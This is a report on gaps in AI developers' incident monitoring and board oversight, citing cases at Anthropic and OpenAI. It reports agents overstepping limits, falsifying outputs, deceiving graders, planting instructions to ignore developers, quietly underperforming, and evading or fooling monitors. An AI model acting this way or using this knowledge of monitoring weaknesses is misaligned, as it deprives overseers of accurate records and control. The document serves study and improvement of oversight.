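Anything the output-only monitor flags also goes to the fuller monitor, which receives about half the text from agent software. Coverage is therefore best for the kinds of work Anthropic expects agents to do most. But rud.is places the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating in the 0.2% row. If Anthropic had sampled whole runs at that rate, it would have had about a 1.2% chance of picking any of the six runs behind the three breaches it disclosed in July.

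Some agent activity leaves no record to sample. Anthropic did not log one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitoring did not cover the subagents either. Staff found the agents only after one subagent deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this without a record. Controls added since then would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but the monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

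Products usually have stronger protection than research. Released models run with classifiers, programs that check inputs and outputs and can block them immediately. Cyber testers often work without some of these safeguards, so the models being tested are often the least restrained. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran only automated reviews of a sample afterwards. It has since built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

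Training had a similar problem. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks, which its models earn rewards for completing, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide on each task that the software flagged, and a backlog built up. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. Faulty training tasks matter to a board because Anthropic has found that they contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

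Internal-only models can also run for a long time before anyone outside a small group examines them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public announcement. A review conducted for release may come too late for risks that arise during internal use.

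Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, and it first gave its internal-only "Model 2" to a limited group with better controls. But according to thezvi, this early review is much shorter than a release review. It consists mostly of discussions among senior staff, and the evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints. At the time of the August report, Model 2 had not yet gone through the full set of pre-release tests. A board that receives only release papers would get no information about the most capable model Anthropic described in that report.

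### Tests and platforms outside the company

All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. A developer in this position depends on its contractor to notice unusual network traffic, and the contractor may assume the developer is reading the transcripts.

In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing company Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not answered the question about unusual activity. According to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*, an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August also began with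 a mistake at Irregular. One contractor can therefore make similar mistakes at two developers, and neither developer's review board will see the connection unless the contractor tells both companies or the companies tell each other.

The largest gap that Anthropic has disclosed was on platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and that outside vendors had vetted them. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Staff would have seen no flags from these platforms and could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

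This gap affected Anthropic's first Risk Report, which went to directors. Anthropic published the report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and it did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August, the company raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The February report may have correctly described everything its writers knew. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar problems it does not know about.

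### How long discovery takes

The time before a developer finds an incident and the time before it tells the public can be very different.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer or tester found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026, about 7 months later | September 2026 |
| Earliest of the three breaches Anthropic disclosed in July | April 2026 | 23–30 July 2026, about 3 months later | 30 July 2026 |
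| Breach by Anthropic's internal research model | June 2026 | 23–30 July 2026, 3 to 8 weeks later | 30 July 2026 |
| Biological classifiers off on contractor platforms | May 2025 to April 2026 | No date reported | 14 August 2026 |
| Contractors' misuse of a key to Anthropic's models | Several weeks, ending in April 2026 | April 2026, after an outside tip | 14 August 2026 |
| Attacks on real targets in UK AISI's tests | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026, within 3 days | 4 August 2026 |
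| OpenAI agents' use of a German wiki | About two months, including part of June 2026 | OpenAI has not said | By 7 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's six cases | From October 2025 | No date reported | 16 September 2026, about 11 months after the earliest |

For the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, nearly all the delay came before the company knew about them. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company told the public within a week of starting its search. Faster reporting to the board would have saved a few days at most, while better detection could have saved months. By contrast, Anthropic contained the misuse of the key within 90 minutes of learning of it but did not disclose it for about four months. None of these accounts gives the date on which directors heard.

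Most of the discoveries came from outsiders or by accident. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar found nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that the company's own systems would have caught the breaches. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. Staff came across those in August while preparing material for METR, and found the January breach among them. Moderators of the German wiki were already deleting the agents' pages in June.

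This list probably makes routine monitoring look worse than it is. A problem that a monitor catches in minutes seldom becomes news, and METR found that the companies' systems caught many cases. UK AISI's experience also shows that discovery can be quick. It ran one challenge 122 times and found that in ten runs models had acted against real targets on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so it had good reason to check what they did there, and it had few runs to check.

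The wiki case is different because people at OpenAI may have known about the activity for some time. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees and did not say when it had learned of the activity. Independent researchers noticed that the agents stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and took this as evidence that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If they are right, the delay in informing the public was at least partly deliberate, and better monitoring would not have prevented that part of it.

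### The six cases and the new deadlines

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe what OpenAI published on 16 September:

- An unreleased model related to Astra put instructions into summaries of its own earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.
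- A model searched public code for other people's access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up company earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-sharing services in October and January without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through Artifactory, the service that also featured in the Hugging Face incident.
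- Agents working together put a workbook on public file-sharing services, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Several of these would be hard to find in an ordinary incident log. A crashed server produces an alert, but a made-up earnings figure looks like a finished task until someone checks it, and a user who received it might have had no reason to report anything.

OpenAI also introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag such a case for review by safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases that involve other organisations, take longer, and Fried and Sabin mention no fixed limit for them. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

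The deadlines are useful because they stop staff from spending months deciding whether a clear case is important. OpenAI says the procedure favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain, which should help with unusual events that people tend to dismiss. But, like OpenAI's 30-minute targets for alerts, the deadlines start only after something is flagged, so they would not have shortened any time the October upload went unnoticed. Security and legal obligations can also delay publication.

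As Fried and Sabin describe it, the procedure sets no separate deadline for telling directors. If directors learned of a case only when the public did, they could find out more than two weeks after the staff. The company could easily send each flagged case to the directors' committee on the day it enters one of the three tracks.

### Summaries written by AI

When staff do review an agent's work, they often begin with an AI model's account of it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, introduced Anthropic's method after the company launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions, then summarises groups of those summaries. A person reads the result and can open the original records if something stands out. The researchers presented the method as promising but early work.

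Anthropic's August report describes a longer version of this process. Monitors flag suspicious traffic, and another stage removes common false alarms. A summarising tool then selects the most worrying actions for the researchers who read about 50 runs a week. They can escalate a case, so a director would typically see a person's summary of activity that software had already filtered and condensed.

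The filter saves a lot of time. According to thezvi, it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, which would turn 18,500 into 100. But in two of the cases Anthropic measured, it also removed most of the genuine problems. Staff will probably still notice a frequent problem if the filter removes genuine problems more or less at random, but they may never see a kind that it regularly removes. A board needs to know how many genuine problems the filter removed as well as how many it let through.

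Summaries can also lose the detail that made an event important. For the agents that put a workbook on a public service, a hypothetical first summary might read, "The agent uploaded the workbook so that another agent could use it." Summarised again with 40 other runs, this could become, "Agents shared files and completed the task." Both summaries are true, but they omit the instruction to use only local files, so a director would have no reason to open the record.

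Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, found a real example in the Hugging Face incident. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change and given it an innocent description. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) treats this as representative of the most severe attempts to deceive people that the team found. According to the full report, an AI analyst wrote the first account of the episode. That account did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive, and the investigators considered it substantially misleading.

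The investigators then asked another AI analyst to review the episode. It suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the plan. This second opinion made the account of the episode worse, though the investigators did not see either analyst lie and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately downplayed the episode. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and Greenblatt estimates that the same model was responsible for about 5% of the agents' activity in the incident.

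Anthropic made a related mistake in its first account of the breaches. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The correction matters to a board because fixing a network setting may be enough after an operational failure, but a reckless model could cause harm somewhere else even after that fix.

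### False records, and reasoning that reveals less

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident also falsified records of their work. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or over 7%, contained false output that agents had deliberately produced. All the examples the investigators saw were tests that a reader could easily notice. Agents also changed some logs they could reach, but OpenAI did not use those logs to make the transcripts. The investigators saw no agent successfully change the original record.

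The 7% figure is therefore compatible with a statement that the logs OpenAI's graders and monitors see were unaffected. A log can be complete and unaltered and still contain false entries. A director who hears that the logs are intact should also ask whether anyone checked their contents against another source, such as network traffic. The investigators' finding covers only 7 to 13 July, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that.

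The agents seem to have been trying mainly to fool the automated scorer, and only rarely to deceive people. That makes their motives less alarming, but the records are no more reliable, because a person who reads a false result can draw the wrong conclusion even if the agent produced it for the scorer.

Reading a model's chain of thought is one way to catch such behaviour, but it may be getting less useful. Nolan reports that OpenAI found in its evaluations that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. A monitor that worked well on Sol could therefore miss more on Astra.

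An experiment at Anthropic suggests that current monitoring depends heavily on models' written reasoning. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company, acting in place of an AI model and trying to get past its monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR took this as evidence that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. This argument is weaker if a model's written reasoning reveals less.

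Training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, so developers try not to reward or penalise it for what it writes in its chain of thought. thezvi quotes Anthropic admitting that mistakes had exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but it then found more.

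Even readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read the chain of thought after the event, on its breaches. They would have missed only one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor concluded that no real harm had occurred.

### When AI reviewers can help

The case for AI reviewers is that people cannot read this much. After Anthropic discovered that the biological classifiers were missing, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the 378, and found no clear misuse. Without the model, staff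 would have had to leave almost all of the 133 million exchanges unchecked.

Human reviewers at Anthropic also made mistakes, sometimes dismissing correct automated warnings about training tasks as false alarms, so the company found that flawed tasks stayed in use longer. An AI reviewer can also read more internal material than a director has time for. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its staff messages, documents and code, and asked whether the August Risk Report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The model described the report as largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published the report without addressing them further.

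These examples support using AI to find material for people to examine, but they less strongly support letting it decide that nothing is wrong. The biological review, for instance, depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous conversations. Staff did not report reading a sample of the conversations it had passed as harmless, so the 62 transcripts cannot show how many dangerous ones it missed.

A model that reviews an agent should preferably come from a different model family. Sol's lenient accounts do not prove that it favoured models like itself, but models with similar training may well miss the same problems, and a second opinion from the same model adds little. A model from another company could help, although the developer would have to let a competitor's system read sensitive transcripts. One of the developer's own older models would be easier to use but could miss things that a newer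 one would understand.

Reviewers should also see the agent's actions and their results separately from its explanation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions from the breach, without the preceding reasoning, the copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. A monitor given the same evidence might have been harder to mislead. But the intention behind an action is often clear only from the reasoning, so a company would probably need one monitor that sees the reasoning, one that doesn't, and a rule that staff look at cases where the two monitors' results differ.

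None of this works if the agent can change or switch off the record that the reviewer reads. The company therefore has to store the original logs where agents cannot write to them and raise an alarm when logging stops. The missing classifiers and the unlogged agent at Anthropic would both have been easier to find if missing data from a system had counted as a warning.

People also have to read some of the material that AI reviewers consider harmless. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers asked Claude to invent new ways of making a model misaligned. Claude only improved existing methods, and it did not openly refuse the task. Staff discovered this three days later, when someone read the notebook.

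## How a board can test whether its data is complete

A board can estimate how much its papers leave out by comparing them with records that the papers' writers did not prepare. Five checks do this, and each misses different things.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace board figures back to raw logs | Wrong or unsupported figures | Anything absent from the papers |
| Trace logged events forward to the board | Events lost in recognition, escalation or drafting | Events that no system logged |
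| Compare incident lists from different teams | Incidents that only one team knew about, with an estimate of those on no list | Kinds of incident that every team overlooks |
| Plant test incidents | Where a report stops, and how long it takes | Kinds of incident that nobody thought to plant |
| Read transcripts at random | Common problems, including ones nobody was looking for | Rare incidents, and ones the reader does not recognise |

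Someone other than the writers has to choose the samples, because writers who know in advance which ten figures the directors will trace can make sure those ten are right.

### Tracing records in both directions

A checker can trace data backwards by picking perhaps 30 figures at random from recent board papers and recalculating each from the original records. For example, if a paper reports that a model took a forbidden action in 12 of 500 runs, the checker opens the transcripts, counts the runs and confirms which version of the model produced them.

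The METR and Redwood Research team that studied the Hugging Face intrusion ran a similar check on its estimates of when actions happened. Its transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from clues in the text. It then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and Greenblatt reports that the estimates were within a few minutes. The sample was small, and the team warned that some of its other estimates could be off by hours.

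In forward tracing, the checker draws a random sample of logged events, decides which ones the board would have wanted to know about, and only then looks for those events in the board's papers. In the earlier illustration, the company logged 900 important events and the board received 216. A checker who traced the 216 back to the logs would find them all correct, and would have to trace forwards from the logs to find that only 24% of the important events had reached the board. If the checker started from the 540 events that staff had recognised as incidents, the share would be 40%, because the events staff missed would be left out. The sample should therefore come from the rawest record available.

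The investigators at OpenAI used this method to test their own evidence. They had a copy of the agents' message board and a separate set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected. They took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they found the writers of only three, though a more detailed search by OpenAI later found the writers of six. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

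OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and linked six more to a particular agent, leaving one unexplained. They discovered only with these extra transcripts that agents had successfully faked the output of some commands, a kind of misconduct they could not see in the earlier selection.

Even the second result, one miss in 100, is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5% by a standard calculation. OpenAI had also found the extra transcripts by searching for the message board's address, so the test could not reveal agents that had communicated only by other routes.

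### Two lists of the same incidents

Monitoring teams, security staff and researchers are likely to keep separate records of problems. A board can compare these records with little effort, and an incident that appears in only one of them is worth asking about. OpenAI had a late-May observation about the agents' messages, a June alert and a July outage. Regular comparison might have brought all three to one person's attention.

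A board can also use two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Suppose monitors find 80 incidents, staff report 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitors found 20 of the 50 that staff reported, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all incidents, the total is 200. The two lists together contain 110 different incidents, so 90 are on neither.

80 × 50 ÷ 20 = 200

The lists contain 110 different incidents (80 + 50 − 20), so if the estimated total of 200 is right, about 90 are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again. Because the overlap is only 20, the estimate has a wide margin of error from chance alone. A standard calculation puts the total between about 140 and 250.

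The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This assumption often fails because monitors and staff are both more likely to catch conspicuous incidents. The lists then overlap more than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimated total too low.

Suppose there are 300 incidents, of which 100 are conspicuous and 200 are subtle. Monitors find 60 conspicuous incidents and 20 subtle ones, while staff report 40 conspicuous incidents and 10 subtle ones. If only chance determines the overlap within each kind, 24 conspicuous incidents and one subtle one will be on both lists. The formula then gives 80 × 50 ÷ 25 = 160, just over half the true total.

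The estimate will instead be too high if staff don't bother to report incidents they know a monitor has flagged. If this halved the overlap in the first example from 20 to 10, the staff list would shrink from 50 incidents to 40, and the estimate would rise from 200 to 320 (80 × 40 ÷ 10). A board should ask how each team finds its incidents before relying on the total. If both teams mainly notice obvious events, the board should treat the estimate as a minimum.

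### Planting test incidents

A board can also have an auditor create simulated incidents and track them. The auditor writes 20 realistic cases, such as an agent requesting a password it does not need, and keeps a sealed list. The auditor inserts some into the activity that monitors check and sends others to on-call staff as reports from colleagues. The auditor then records how far each case gets and when, and reveals the test before anyone alerts an outside organisation or shuts down a real service.

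If 14 of the 20 reached the board's papers, the success rate would be 70%, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The company would learn more from the six failures. If the monitor missed one and responders closed the other five as harmless, a better monitor would not help much.

METR has done part of this at two developers. It tried to get past Anthropic's monitors and worked with OpenAI to stress-test its monitoring. Such exercises mainly test whether a monitor can catch bad behaviour. A board needs the test to also cover what happens after the alarm, because on 27 June OpenAI's alarm worked but the responders let the run continue.

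Planted incidents tend to be easier to recognise than real ones, because the person who writes them already knows what makes them incidents. Staff who expect tests may also dismiss a real alarm as a drill. The company can reduce this risk by requiring staff to treat every alert as real until the auditor tells them otherwise.

### Reading transcripts at random

In random reading, people read transcripts that a computer has picked at random from the whole collection, without filtering for signs of trouble. It is the only one of the five checks that does not depend on someone having logged, reported or imagined an incident.

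Suppose staff read 3,000 transcripts and find no incidents. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of transcripts read is a quick way to estimate this limit. In a collection of 10 million transcripts, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 incidents.

The true number of incidents could be zero, but a director who reads "no incidents in 3,000 transcripts" is unlikely to guess that it could also be as high as 10,000. This upper limit assumes that readers recognise every incident they see. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to 20,000.

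Reading a random sample of transcripts can easily miss a large incident. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. If their transcripts were among 10 million, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 30% chance of including any of them.

Reducing the upper limit from 10,000 incidents to 100 would require reading 300,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, that would take about 13 people a year. Sampling where an incident would do the most harm is more efficient. If 1 million of the 10 million transcripts came from agents with access to sensitive systems, finding no incidents in a sample of 3,000 from that group would put the upper limit there at about 1,000. The 50 or so agent runs that Anthropic's researchers read each week cannot be used for this calculation, because software selects them for being worrying.

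### Internal audit

Directors need these checks to be run by someone who does not answer to the managers who prepare the board's papers. Listed companies and banks usually give this work to an internal audit function, which tests the organisation's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group Arcadia Impact, considers how this could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits, and the board approves it. If the auditor reported to the chief executive instead, the directors would again depend on one person for their information, as OpenAI's former directors say they did.

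The plan has to specify what the auditors examine. Audits of a model test its dangerous abilities and its safeguards. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and are the most likely to delay a release. Audits of the surrounding systems cover logging, monitoring, access controls and incident response. Audits of governance cover escalation, release decisions and the board's own oversight, and their findings stay valid longest.

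Systems and governance matter most to whether a board's data is complete. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for 11 months. A system audit could have found this by checking whether each platform was sending any flagged conversations to the log.

Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors might see into four kinds:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts
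- procedural, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, evaluation results and code

Auditors who see only the first two can confirm that a company has a procedure for escalating incidents, but not that anyone follows it. Forward tracing requires incident records and logs.

Data can be tested anywhere from once a year to continuously. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, so three models could launch before an annual audit's findings are reported. They recommend different frequencies for different subjects. A developer could have software check every hour that each system is still sending logs, trace a sample of events every quarter, and review its escalation rules once a year or after a serious incident.

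The company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then show its most sensitive material to fewer people. But an employee is less independent than an outsider, and one who owns shares in a founder-led company and wants to stay there may hesitate to tell the board that the founder's reports are incomplete.

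### Outside audit and its levels of assurance

Outside auditors are better placed to deliver that message, but they depend more on what the company shows them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions.

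The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and assesses risks across the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and only level 4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

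A director should therefore not treat a clean audit today as proof that management has hidden nothing. The levels are still useful because the auditor must use them to state how much of the evidence came from the company and was not checked.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, a finding that the logs cover all agents would expire when the company introduced an agent platform the auditor had not examined. They recommend that boards receive full reports even when the public gets a redacted version, which would spare directors some of the limits outside readers face.

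Internal and outside auditors would do best with different tasks. Internal auditors can follow incidents all year and know where the records are. Outside auditors can check whether the internal auditors had enough access and whether the evidence supports their conclusions.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigation is the best-documented example of what outsiders can learn from a developer after an incident. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Greenblatt of Redwood at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

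The investigators could answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the 7 to 13 July given in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The extra days added little in practice, because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. Otherwise, they had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from those days. The days with the least evidence therefore included the alert of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July, when OpenAI could still have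 prevented the intrusion.

Much of the data came late. The team began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board, and received the full copy late on the last day of its first visit. On 3 August it asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to have the team continue because assembling the data would take substantially longer. After the team warned in its next draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, OpenAI collected the fuller set, which arrived on 15 August, 17 days after the agreement. The prospect of that warning being published may have helped persuade OpenAI to collect the data.

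The investigators also could not run the internal-only model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same again, or worse, in slightly different conditions.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgment in the text, and they said it had not.

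Critics objected that three people were too few and that the questions omitted the most important matters, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Some argued that the report was not independent because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the investigators again. They wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

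The investigators accept part of this. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Greenblatt acknowledges that they considered their relationship with OpenAI and the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, praise the staff's openness and call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

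OpenAI set a good precedent for sharing raw evidence by letting outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts of its models misbehaving, which few companies would allow. But the outsiders' report has a serious gap as a source of assurance for a board, because it does not assess how managers handled the warnings. OpenAI's directors could ask for the private version, which would avoid most of the redactions but leave the same gap. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but a company's own advisers are a weaker check on its management.

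METR had already proposed a more thorough investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedy would address the cause. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

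METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to supply basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was narrow by this standard. A board could accept such a report as an initial one if it also commissioned the rest of the investigation.

### Whether the promised evaluators are in place

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which evaluators had long wanted. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release reveals little about the company's monitoring or its response to incidents. A board that doubts its own data needs to know about both.

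By late November, both companies had begun carrying out the promise, Anthropic more fully than OpenAI. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes work with four organisations.

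| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Employee-like access under way |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Embedded evaluation | Named in September, before the terms of access were settled |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
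| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors | Agreement on the second task only preliminary |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has signed an agreement with OpenAI but did not give a start date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, so work may not have begun. Its team will have access to agreed models and periods and to staff OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

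In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

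Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

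Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened staff are unlikely to tell an evaluator which incidents are missing from the log.

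Anthropic's arrangements have a different problem. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. METR is a stronger choice on this point, though it also needs Anthropic's permission to be embedded at the company.

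The scope of these projects matters as much as the depth of access to a board worried about missing data. For its first task at OpenAI, METR gets transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run. METR could trace incidents within that run and estimate how many OpenAI had missed, but it could not tell the directors whether incidents from other runs had reached them. Transluce will review the quality of tests, but not whether the board saw all the results.

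### Secrecy, delay and scarce expertise

Developers have real secrets to protect, because an evaluator who learns how a company trains its best model could take that knowledge to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It now lets its previous evaluators decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking approval of whole reports.

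One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also tie up scarce evaluators and keep them from noticing faults that two companies share. The contractor Irregular made similar mistakes in tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an evaluator with access to only one company might have thought the error was isolated. Clean rooms, where auditors can read sensitive records but not take them away, seem a better compromise. Gomez and colleagues also suggest time limits on access and different levels of access for different auditors.

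Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information from directors than from the public, because directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. A developer can reasonably publish a redacted report and give its board the full one.

Delay is harder to avoid. The OpenAI investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, and several of its most important findings came from the last visit. A board that waited for a full root-cause investigation before every release could rarely approve one. It can instead require the quick checks before each release and reserve the long investigation for a model that has caused a serious incident. It can restrict that model's use in the meantime.

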